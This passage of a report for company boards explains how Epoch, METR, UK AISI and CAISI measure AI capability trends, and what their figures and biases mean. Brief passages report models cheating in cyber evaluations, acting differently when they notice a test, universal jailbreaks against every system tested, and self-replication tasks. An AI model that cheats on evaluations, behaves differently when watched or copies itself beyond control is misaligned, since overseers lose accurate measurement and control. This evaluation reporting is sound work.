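Because Epoch estimates everything together, new scores for one model can change the values of others. Gemini 3 Pro's value fell from 154.0 in an earlier Epoch analysis to 153.1 in September 2026. In June, the news site ProPakistani reported Epoch's values as 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and by September they had risen to 162.5 and 161.7. Those increases equal more than a month of progress at the current pace.

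New benchmarks can also stretch or shrink the whole scale. If new data reduced the estimated gap between the two anchor models by 10%, Epoch would still call that gap 20 points, so each point would represent less progress. Claude Fable 5's lead over GPT-5 would grow from 12.5 points to almost 14, and the trend would rise from 14 points a year to about 15.6, although nothing about the models had changed. The ratio between the earlier and later paces of progress would stay the same. Epoch has also said it may revisit the anchors.

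When a director compares a value noted in June with one published in November, part of the difference comes from Epoch's revisions, so both values should come from the same release of the index. Epoch can revise past values more easily than METR can, because it can apply a new method to old scores even after a developer has withdrawn the model.

### How Epoch detected the speed-up of 2024

On a single benchmark, it's hard to tell a change in the pace of progress from the S-shaped curve that scores follow. Ho and colleagues wanted a common scale because it makes long-run trends visible. A speed-up appears there as a steeper line of record scores. The test for a speed-up is whether a line that gets steeper predicts later models' scores better than a straight one does.

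The first of two Epoch analyses found that the pace of the best ECI score had increased by 90% in April 2024. It also noted a 40% increase in METR's time horizons that October. The second, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured how well the curve predicted the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. A complicated curve gains no advantage from matching past data closely, because the test scores only its predictions of later models.

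They did this for four measures:

- the ECI
- METR's time horizons
- an index built from several maths benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML

Three of the four measures, all but the WeirdML index, showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Two separate straight lines fit those three best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. For any one measure, several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. Moss had much the same difficulty with METR's data.

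The three measures overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The maths index and the ECI both include FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. All three measures also rely heavily on programming and maths, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can train models on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers, so progress there may have sped up more than elsewhere. WeirdML may be a sign of this, because it gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a speed-up.

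One analysis dates the change to April 2024, and the other dates it to the release of the first reasoning models five months later. The jump in scores when those models arrived may explain the difference. In Epoch's September data, the line for reasoning models starts almost five points above the line for other models. A line that can bend but not jump has to start bending early to reach the higher scores.

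A speed-up also takes time to detect. Epoch's analysis dating this one to April 2024 used results for Gemini 3 Pro, which was released in November 2025, so it came out at least 19 months after the change. Analysts could have looked earlier, but with data from fewer models.

Epoch's prediction interval gives a rough idea of how long a new speed-up would take to stand out. In June 2026 the top of the interval was about five points above the trend line and rising by almost 17 points a year. If the pace of progress had doubled that month to about 28 points a year, record scores would have taken around five months to rise above the interval. If the pace had instead become 1.4 times as fast, the figure METR estimated for all developers, they would have taken more than a year and a half. Several records in a row above the trend line would hint at a speed-up sooner, but a board shouldn't take an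 unbroken trend as proof that nothing has changed in the past few months.

### Whether one scale is enough

The ECI assumes that one number can describe a model's ability across very different tests, and there is good evidence that this is roughly true. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For benchmarks from different categories, it was still 0.68. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of this agreement is unsurprising, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. The correlations therefore exaggerate how well the rankings agree among models of the same generation, which is the more relevant comparison for a board.

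Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for what a single number misses. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the sum that accounts for the most remaining variation and is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component, which looked like general capability, captured about half of the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed.

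The second was only borderline significant when compared with random data. Models scored high on it if they did well at multi-step computer and office tasks and badly at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The post treats this as weak evidence that a model's skills partly reflect what its developer chose to work on. If one underlying ability determined all of a model's skills, a developer that improved its model at coding would also improve it at maths.

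That analysis had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which may have hidden some of the differences between models. But the pattern partly reappeared in September 2026. Epoch also calculates versions of the index from only the maths or only the software engineering benchmarks. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on maths but 164 on software engineering, the skill that matters most for automating AI research. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 on software engineering, although Astra was two points ahead of it on the general index.

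Also in September, outside researchers published a Bayesian version of the index with four scales instead of one. They wanted to compare people with models, which a single scale could not do because most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern. The four scales roughly corresponded to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, multi-step work ("agentic capabilities") and older question-answering tests. This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did. The trend for multi-step work seemed to be speeding up with the latest releases.

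These four scales are far from settled. The researchers had scores for only about 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. To get a stable answer, they had to assume that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at every skill, and that new models tend to improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of their ten runs placed some of the human groups and older models differently. The results support using more than one scale more strongly than they support using exactly four.

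### Following a single dangerous skill

A general index can rise steadily while one dangerous skill improves much faster or more slowly. Suppose a model has scores on ten equally weighted benchmarks, and on one it performs as if it were 20 points more capable than on the others. Its general score rises by only about two points, less than two months of normal progress. If the index has no benchmark for the skill, the score doesn't rise at all.

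According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, almost none of the benchmarks behind the general index cover cybersecurity, so Epoch built a separate Cyber ECI with 34 additional benchmarks. It covers some models that have no general ECI score, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

A board that worries about hacking can't use the Cyber ECI to see how fast models' hacking skills are growing, because Epoch scales its maths, software and cyber indices so that each rises at the same overall pace as the general one. If models had improved at maths twice as fast as at everything else, the maths index would still rise by about 14 points a year. The indices can show that one developer's models have gone from weak to strong in a field, relative to other models, or that a single model has made a sudden jump.

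To measure growth in one skill, a board has to use the individual benchmark scores. Epoch AI publishes the cyber results behind its index as a downloadable table, and its website has pages for individual benchmarks, including Cybench for hacking, OSWorld for operating a computer and PostTrainBench for training other AI models. For long software projects, MirrorCode, which Epoch developed with METR, is useful because the best model scored 56% in July, so the benchmark can still measure improvement. In its tasks, models work alone, sometimes for weeks, to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long.

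Some of the scores on Epoch AI's website come from its own tests, and others come from leaderboards or developers. Epoch's own scores are better for tracking trends because it runs its tests with consistent settings.

The formula behind the index also helps interpret scores on a single benchmark. For a score s, ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) should rise in proportion to capability, which corrects for the flattening of scores near 0% and 100%. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the rise from 10% to 88% is 4.2 units, and the rise from 88% to 98% is another 1.9. By this measure, the last 10-point gain represents almost half as much progress as the 78-point gain before it. The comparison is approximate because Epoch ran the test for Claude Fable 5, while OpenAI reported the score for GPT-6 Astra. A few faulty questions could also change the result considerably when scores are this close to 100%.

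Epoch's data cover some dangers much better than others. In June 2026, its website listed no benchmark dedicated to biological or chemical weapons, so a board that wants outside figures on those weapons needs another source.

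## Government institutes' trend reports on dangerous capabilities

Government institutes test models on skills that general indices mostly leave out, including biology that could help someone make a weapon. They report results separately for each area of danger and often compare models with people. A board worried about misuse may want to know things that a general score of 160 doesn't show, such as whether a model gives better laboratory advice than a trained biologist or can carry out a hack that normally requires ten years' experience.

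The fullest set of such results is the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AISI, which came out on 18 December 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). It draws on two years of tests on more than 30 models. Until then, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, as AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains. Most of the charts show the best result that any model had reached by each date, so they track the strongest models and not typical ones. These are the main trends that AISI reported:

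| Area | Task | Human yardstick | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Apprentice-level difficulty | Just over 10% success, early 2024 | 50%, 2025 |
| Biology | Open-ended questions | Score of PhD-level experts | 40% below experts, 2022 | 60% above, 2025 |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | Questions about failed experiments | Score of PhD-level experts | First model above experts, mid-2024 | Almost 90% above, 2025 |
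| Autonomy | Software tasks of an hour or more | Expert working time | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Self-replication | 11 simplified tasks | None | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Safeguards | Getting a model to answer forbidden biology requests | Working time of an expert attacker | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

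### Cyber attacks

AISI sorts its cyber tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. In 2025 it tested the first model to complete any expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years of experience in the field.

AISI's difficulty levels are loosely defined. AISI describes an apprentice as having less than a year of experience in its summary, but one to three years in its glossary. It also gives no success rate for real apprentices, so a model that completes half the apprentice-level tasks could be better or worse than an apprentice. There are also few expert-level tasks. The 70-task set in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* has eight, compared with 25 at apprentice level, so solving one more expert-level task adds 12.5 percentage points to a model's score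 at that level.

AISI also used METR's method to measure time horizons for cyber tasks, relying mostly on experts' estimates of how long the tasks would take people. The 50% horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated a doubling time of roughly eight months and called that an upper bound. Its scores probably understate what models can do, because two weeks of work on a scaffold raised one leading model's results by nearly ten percentage points.

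### Biology and chemistry

AISI tested human experts on its biology and chemistry questions. The experts, who had PhDs or equivalent professional experience, scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AISI reports models' results relative to those scores, so "60% above experts" in biology means that the best model got about 61% of the available marks. The questions cover a wide range of topics, which favours models trained on text from many fields over people who specialise in one. A model that beats the average expert score may therefore still be worse than a specialist in their own field.

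Other tests come closer to laboratory work. Models wrote protocols, or step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and other language models graded them from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed some of them in a laboratory. By mid-2025, models also gave better advice than experts on problems shown in photographs, such as a contaminated dish. They still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish.

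The most useful result for judging danger comes from an experiment in which non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus. Those with access to AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The practical effect depends on how often the internet group succeeded, which AISI doesn't report. The odds ratio would mean that about 34% of the AI group succeeded if 10% of the internet group did, but only about 4.5% if 1% did.

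Researchers call this kind of effect uplift. NIST, the US standards agency, is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring it, so more comparable studies may follow.

### Autonomy and safeguards

The self-replication tasks test skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power or passing a bank's identity checks. Models did best at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed in the real world. The rise from 5% to 60% shows progress on these 11 tasks, but without a human comparison it doesn't show how hard they are.

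If models deliberately did badly in tests, all these trends would understate their capabilities. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests for written reasoning about underperforming and found none. In a few cases, though, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently.

The safeguards result compares only two models, so it is not really a trend. AISI found universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards for many kinds of forbidden request, for every system it tested. Simple, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, because differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI thinks the main factor is how much effort the developer puts into its defences, so a board can't infer the strength of its own company's safeguards from progress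 at other companies.

### What AISI withholds

AISI doesn't name the models behind its results or their developers. It keeps its high-risk tasks and the details of how it runs them secret, to avoid helping anyone cause harm. Secrecy also prevents developers from training their models on the tasks.

Outsiders can't rerun AISI's tests or judge whether an "expert-level" task deserves the label. They can't tell whether a jump in its chart came from one company or several, which matters to a director who wants to know whether competitors are catching up. They also can't correct for a flaw that AISI itself points out. AISI dates each model by its first release, but it tested later versions of some models from before 2025. This makes those models look better than they were at release and makes progress look slower.

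Directors may be able to learn more than the public. If AISI has tested their company's models and shared the results with management, the board can ask to see them.

### AISI's measurements in 2026

AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions, but its list of publications showed no second one as of 26 October 2026. It has instead published separate studies, mostly on cyber attacks, and these do name models.

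AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, covers 80% time horizons for cyber tasks. In February, AISI estimated that these had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Dropping any single model from the February data gives 4.1 to 5.0 months, so the faster pace doesn't depend on one exceptional result. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above the trend.

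AISI couldn't say how far above, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six take people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. It did so with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. AISI keeps the limit low so it can compare models over time.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed in July that the limit has a large effect. Raising it to 50 million tokens increases the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly two hours to 14. Newer models also make better use of the extra tokens, so the trend for models from the previous year is about 60% steeper at the higher limit. That would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about three. These are the newest figures AISI has published for cyber task length, and they predate GPT-6 Astra and the other models that led in the autumn. The 14-hour figure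 also relies on extending a fitted curve, since the longest task AISI described in May takes 12 hours.

Cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step, leave models more room to improve. The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, would take an expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower. Nobody defends either network, so these results don't show how a model would do against a well-protected company. AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which could have inflated some scores.

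AISI's latest public comparison of models with PhD-level biologists dates from December 2025 and includes no model newer than October 2025. Its 2026 publications on biology address narrower questions, such as whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from a published paper.

### How many months Chinese models trail American ones

The main American counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, which now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It also tests American developers' models, some under agreements with the companies, but its recent published evaluations concentrate on Chinese models. NIST explains that a White House plan directs the center to publish evaluations of Chinese models. The center evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking in November.

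In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the best American models. It had fitted a form of item response theory to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The chance that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

This is Epoch's formula without the steepness term, and CAISI applies it to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. CAISI gives equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts capability to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

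DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time. The lag can also be measured in months by finding an earlier American model that reached the same level. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

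How far DeepSeek's model appears to trail American models depends heavily on the benchmarks. On those DeepSeek chose to report, its model matched American models only two months older. On six of CAISI's nine current benchmarks, it came within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5. On the other three, two of which are not public, it was at least 33 points behind. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. Developers are less likely to have trained on the answers to private tests, but outsiders can't check the results.

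Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a newer Chinese model was comparable to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber. CAISI didn't state the lag in months this time, but the models' release dates imply about six months overall and four in cyber. CAISI had changed its set of benchmarks between the two assessments, so the apparent drop in the overall lag from eight months to six may partly reflect the different tests.

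AISI independently supports the cyber result, having also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on its own short cyber tasks. On cyber ranges, it matched GLM-5.2 with the older Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. AISI puts the lag for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. For a board, this lag is roughly how long its company's safeguards on a dangerous skill can delay misuse before a freely available model offers the same skill.

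A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in capability. If the length of cyber tasks that models can handle doubles every eight months, a lag of six to ten months means the leaders can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open-weight models can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. By this rough calculation, the gap in ability didn't shrink even though open-weight models trailed by less time. Mowshowitz made a similar point in *On Kimi K3* about another Chinese model, which he guessed was about six months behind.

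UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) doesn't estimate how many months the model is behind American ones. On a cyber range called The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the range once in ten attempts. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

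GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the same benchmark in the joint assessment but 21% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. A difference of a few points between two government publications may therefore come from the testing rather than the models.

### Other institutes and the International AI Safety Report

No other national institute seems to publish measurements repeated often enough to form a comparable series. The two institutes work with others through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to NIST and AISI, the Network's main products are recommended practices, open questions and joint testing exercises. These can help a director judge whether a test was well designed, but they don't show how fast capabilities are growing.

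The International AI Safety Report reviews the research on AI progress and risks and describes where experts disagree. It does not apply one test to successive models. AISI coordinated the interim version of May 2024, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it. If a later edition expresses more concern about cyber attacks, the change may reflect more capable models, better studies or a different weighing of the old ones. If such a review quotes a trend that an institute measured, a board that treats the quotation as independent confirmation counts the same evidence twice.

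### Testing a cyber forecast against AISI's trend

Suppose that in July 2026 a company's best model has an 80% cyber time horizon of two hours, measured with 2.5 million tokens per task. Management projects a horizon of eight hours by July 2027, which means doubling every six months. The board asks whether this rate fits AISI's trend.

A board that relied on December's *Frontier AI Trends Report* would have found the company's forecast of eight hours too high, because with the report's eight-month doubling time, two hours would grow to only 5.7 hours in a year. A board that had read AISI's May 2026 update would have found the same forecast too low. With the update's 4.7-month doubling time, two hours would grow to 11.7 hours, and the range from 4.1 to 5.0 months gives between 10.6 and 15.2 hours.

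The token limit matters even more. At 50 million tokens, AISI already puts the best models at about 14 hours, well above the eight hours the company expects a year later at the lower limit. An attacker could easily afford the extra tokens, since AISI paid roughly $85 for a run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6. If management based its safeguards on the eight-hour figure, it would underestimate what an attacker willing to use more tokens could do.

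AISI's published detail supports some parts of this comparison better than others:

| What the board wants to compare | What AISI publishes | Can the board compare it? |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | Doubling times, with the success threshold and token limit | Yes, if the company uses the same ones |
| Current level | Time horizons for some named models, on private tasks | Only roughly, unless AISI tested the company's model |
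| Skill level | Success rates on apprentice-level or expert-level tasks | No, because AISI gives no conversion from hours to levels |
| Ability to attack a defended network | Results on networks without defenders | No |

The growth rate is therefore the best thing for the directors to question first. If management defends a doubling time of six months, they can ask why it expects its models to improve more slowly than the ones AISI measured, and what the forecast would be at 50 million tokens.

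## How the sources differ in coverage, timing and independence

METR, Epoch and AISI all publish trends that a director could use to judge how fast AI is improving, but they cover different models, publish at different speeds and have different ties to the companies they measure. For some questions, a board has little choice of source. For example, AISI is the only one of the three that tracks how models compare with biologists.

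| | METR | Epoch AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Length of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks | General capability across 59 benchmarks | Separate dangerous skills, including cyber, biology and autonomy |
| Models included | Notable public models, as capacity allows | 264 models since 2023 | More than 30 by December 2025, unnamed in the trends report |
| Delay after release | From almost none to several months | Under a month for Claude Fable 5 | Weeks for some single evaluations, at least two months for the trends report |
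| Unreleased models | Tests some, but publishes their horizons only after release | Absent unless someone publishes scores | Absent from trend charts, which date models by release |
| Secrecy of tasks | About 85% private | Varies by benchmark | High-risk tasks secret |
| Publication rhythm | Irregular | Continuous | One trends report, then separate studies |
| Raw data | Test results and code, but not all the human timing data | Scores and code | Mostly aggregated results |

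Access to raw data matters when management disputes a trend. Nguyen and Fithian could recalculate METR's horizons because METR publishes its results. A company's staff could do the same, or rerun Epoch's index, but they couldn't recalculate the trends in AISI's report, which presents only aggregated results, as techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes.

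### Missing and late models

METR warns readers not to treat its horizons as "a complete record of the most capable models". In August 2026 its page listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, all recent models, without values. On 6 October the last logged update was still the one from 8 May, according to Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking*, although Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra had come out in the meantime. If horizons had kept doubling every 131 days, as they did on version 1.1 for models since 2023, the longest one would have grown 2.2-fold in those five months. A director who assumed that the longest horizon on METR's chart was still the longest in the field would then have underestimated the true figure by roughly that factor.

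METR has limited capacity and tends to prioritize evaluations that inform assessments of autonomous AI, so a model's absence from the chart doesn't suggest that it is weak. AISI published its own cyber evaluation of GPT-5.5 in the spring and found the model to be among the strongest it had tested on those tasks.

Early access also affects when a model appears on the chart. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025 (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025) and added it to the chart on 19 November. Google released Gemini 3 Pro the same month, but METR did not add it until 3 February 2026. Anyone comparing OpenAI with Google on the chart in January would have seen OpenAI's November model but not Google's.

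Epoch usually has a value sooner because it can use scores that other people publish. But the first value may depend on only a few benchmarks, so a board that needs a figure in the week of a release should expect it to change.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

Public series mostly leave out models that a company uses only internally, though METR sees some of them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that developers sometimes give METR access to nonpublic models and proprietary information, which it protects with six levels of confidentiality. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public.

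A leading company's own figures should therefore normally run ahead of the public ones. If it has each new model for three months before release, its best internal model should be about 3.5 points above its best public one on Epoch's index, at a growth rate of 14 points a year. On METR's measure, with a doubling time of 131 days, that model's time horizon should be 1.6 times as long as the public one's. If the company projects that its best internal model will only match the public trend, the projection is probably too low, unless the company expects to lose its lead.

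A public series understates the growth rate if the delay between finishing a model and releasing it gets longer, though a constant delay has no effect. If companies go from a two-month delay to a five-month delay over a year, the public series shows only nine months of progress for that year, so its slope is a quarter too low. This could already be happening, since Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had no plans to release a model that appeared stronger than its best public one.

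METR has dealt with unreleased models by extrapolating from the trend. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report* notes that a model could automate AI research, or copy itself and operate outside anyone's control, before its developer releases it. METR therefore also assessed the risk from models that might follow over the next six months, assuming no break in the trend. This allows for steady progress inside companies, but not for a sudden jump.

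### Money, access and the right to redact

METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It lists foundations, individual donors and AISI among its funders, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. But AI companies give METR a lot of free use of their models, and an evaluator that needs a company's cooperation has a reason not to offend that company. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, gave this free access as an example when she wrote in her *Quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

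This matters more for METR's reviews of individual companies than for its time horizons. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. The time horizons describe public models, and METR's policy is to publish any estimate it can stand behind.

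Epoch AI depends heavily on one donor. Its *Funders* page lists amounts for about $50 million of donations, of which about $48 million came from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Epoch has also worked for companies whose models it ranks, evaluating models for Google DeepMind and xAI and running a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic. It invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. One of its criteria for choosing partners is whether it will have full editorial independence.

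Google DeepMind funded the paper that introduced the index's method, and some of its safety researchers helped write it. Epoch AI describes the index itself as an independent product to which it has full rights. The formula treats all developers alike. Outsiders can inspect the code, so they would probably notice if the calculation favoured Google's models, but a bias in the choice of benchmarks would be harder to spot.

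OpenAI's connection to the index is more direct, because it commissioned FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Impact report 2025* describes Tier 4, the hardest part, as 50 problems, with two public and 20 in a private holdout set. The holdout set helps Epoch check whether a model does better on problems its developer might have seen. But with 20 problems Epoch can detect only a large difference, because a model that solves half of such problems on average could easily score 40% or 60% by chance. OpenAI's directors should therefore give less weight to a lead on FrontierMath than to a lead on a benchmark the company had no part in creating.

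AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its budget doesn't depend on donors or AI companies. But it works closely with those companies and shares results with them.

The three bodies also have ties to each other. AISI helps fund METR and makes the software METR uses to run its tests. METR hired Epoch in 2025 to build a software engineering benchmark, and Jean-Stanislas Denain, a lead author on the index paper, now works at METR. These ties make the three more likely to share assumptions, but give them no obvious reason to favour a particular company.

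### Scores that come from developers

Epoch's index now includes 59 benchmarks, up from 41 in its overview. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 13 that Epoch runs itself, 32 for which it uses outside leaderboards, and 14 for which it relies on developers' reports. Developers therefore supply the results for about 24% of the benchmarks, but their share of the individual scores could be higher or lower because most models have scores on only some benchmarks.

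The 24% probably overstates developers' influence on the values of the newest models. Most of the 14 benchmarks are old tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, on which the best models score close to the maximum, so their scores carry little information. These tests matter more for models from 2023, where the trend begins. If developers overstated those models' scores, growth since then would look slower than it was. The 14 also include Cybench, a hacking test, and a board worried about cyber attacks might want to use its scores directly.

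Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results. Its own tests and independently run leaderboards reduce this problem because they report unfavorable scores too. But some leaderboards accept submissions, and Epoch AI relies on the benchmarks' creators to verify them.

Developers' scores can differ considerably from Epoch's. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, while Epoch's average over 16 runs was 55%. Correcting for guessing among four options lowers the scores to 53% and 40%. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.1 (an illustrative value), that difference corresponds to about five points of capability, or more than four months of progress at the recent pace. The error would have less effect on the full index, which also uses the model's other scores, but it would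 matter more for a new model with only four or five scores.

Epoch's own tests can be flawed too. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in Tiers 1–3 and 40% in Tier 4. Epoch now rescales the old scores to allow for these errors, so a model that got 30% on Tier 4 counts as having scored 50%.

### When a company is measured against itself

A leading company's own results are part of the trend its directors use to check its projections. Claude Fable 5 held the record on Epoch's index for much of the summer of 2026, so an Anthropic director who checked the company's projection against the trend in record scores was partly checking it against Anthropic's own results.

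Suppose one company holds every record and gains 14 points a year, while its rivals gain 10. The record line then also rises by 14 points a year. If the company doubles its pace to 28 points a year, the record line does too, and the company still seems to be moving exactly with the field. Its directors would see the change only if they compared the company with its rivals, whose scores are still rising by 10 points a year.

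The solution is to recalculate the trend without the company's own models. With Epoch's index, analysts should remove those models before fitting the formula, because each model's scores affect the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks and therefore every other model's value. METR's estimates suggest that excluding a company's models could change the trend noticeably. METR found that progress had sped up 1.4-fold across all developers, but this figure included Anthropic, whose progress had sped up more, so the figure for Anthropic's rivals alone was probably lower.

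Companies can also influence a series through training. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could train its models on similar work and raise their horizons, perhaps without meaning to. One commenter replied that the exponential trend also rests on six years of results and on similar trends in other datasets. This defends the long-run slope well, but a single company's latest horizon could still depend on a few tasks.

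### Predicting a METR horizon from an Epoch score

When METR has no value for a model, people sometimes estimate one from Epoch's index. They take the models that have both measures, fit a line that predicts the logarithm of the horizon from the index score, and read off the missing value. Epoch AI noted that when it launched the index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the horizon. In that case:

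predicted horizon = known horizon × 2^(difference in index score ÷ 5)

If a model with a score of 140 has a two-hour horizon, a model with a score of 150 should have an eight-hour horizon, since the horizon doubles every five points. This rule also fits the growth rates of the two series. Gaining 14 points a year would mean 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, which matches METR's doubling time of 131 days.

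However, small errors in the index become large errors in the predicted horizon in hours. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 extends a little over three points in each direction, which would make that prediction uncertain by a factor of about 1.6 either way even if the line were exactly right.

One forecaster tried a more elaborate version in February 2026, before METR had published horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The forecaster added newer benchmarks to the index, refitted it and compared the results with METR's measured horizons for eight models. Opus had only four usable scores and Codex had three, with one benchmark in common. Codex scored slightly higher on that benchmark, 65% to 63%. But Opus had an extremely high score on ARC-AGI-2, which was the hardest benchmark according to the fit, so its predicted horizon was far longer than Codex's.

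Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. Adding them lowered the forecaster's estimate of how difficult ARC-AGI-2 was and raised it for SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. This moved Codex slightly ahead of Opus and gave Gemini a clear lead, with a predicted horizon of 11 hours. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Opus and, according to Metavert, between six and seven for Gemini. These best estimates put Opus ahead of Gemini, the reverse of the prediction, although METR's intervals are wide enough that the true order is uncertain. The forecaster had already suspected that developers' choice of which scores to publish was distorting the predictions.

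People still use such conversions. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives one that puts the best models' time horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, at an 80% success rate. Naam objects that such figures far exceed what AI achieves in real work inside companies, but this one also looks doubtful by METR's own measurements. METR's 80% horizon for Opus 4.6, from February, was about 70 minutes. Reaching 26.7 hours by September would have taken 4.5 doublings in about seven months, or one every seven weeks, almost twice as fast as the 89-day doubling time METR found for models since 2024. Part of the gap may come from an unusually low 80% figure for Opus, since its confidence interval ran from 27 to 170 minutes.

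The conversion is also slightly circular. Epoch left METR's horizons out of the index at launch but now includes them as one of the 59 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that Epoch takes the figures directly from METR's analysis. If METR has measured a model, its index score already reflects part of what the line is meant to predict. The line will seem to fit these models a little better than it would fit models METR hasn't measured, whose horizons are the ones people want to predict.

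A board could use a converted horizon to tell whether a model's horizon is closer to four hours or forty, but it shouldn't challenge an internal projection just for differing from the converted figure by a factor of two.

### Whether two series that agree count twice

METR's time horizons and Epoch's index both grew faster in 2024, and some commentators have used one as a check on the other. The two are separate pieces of evidence only if the same error could not have affected both.

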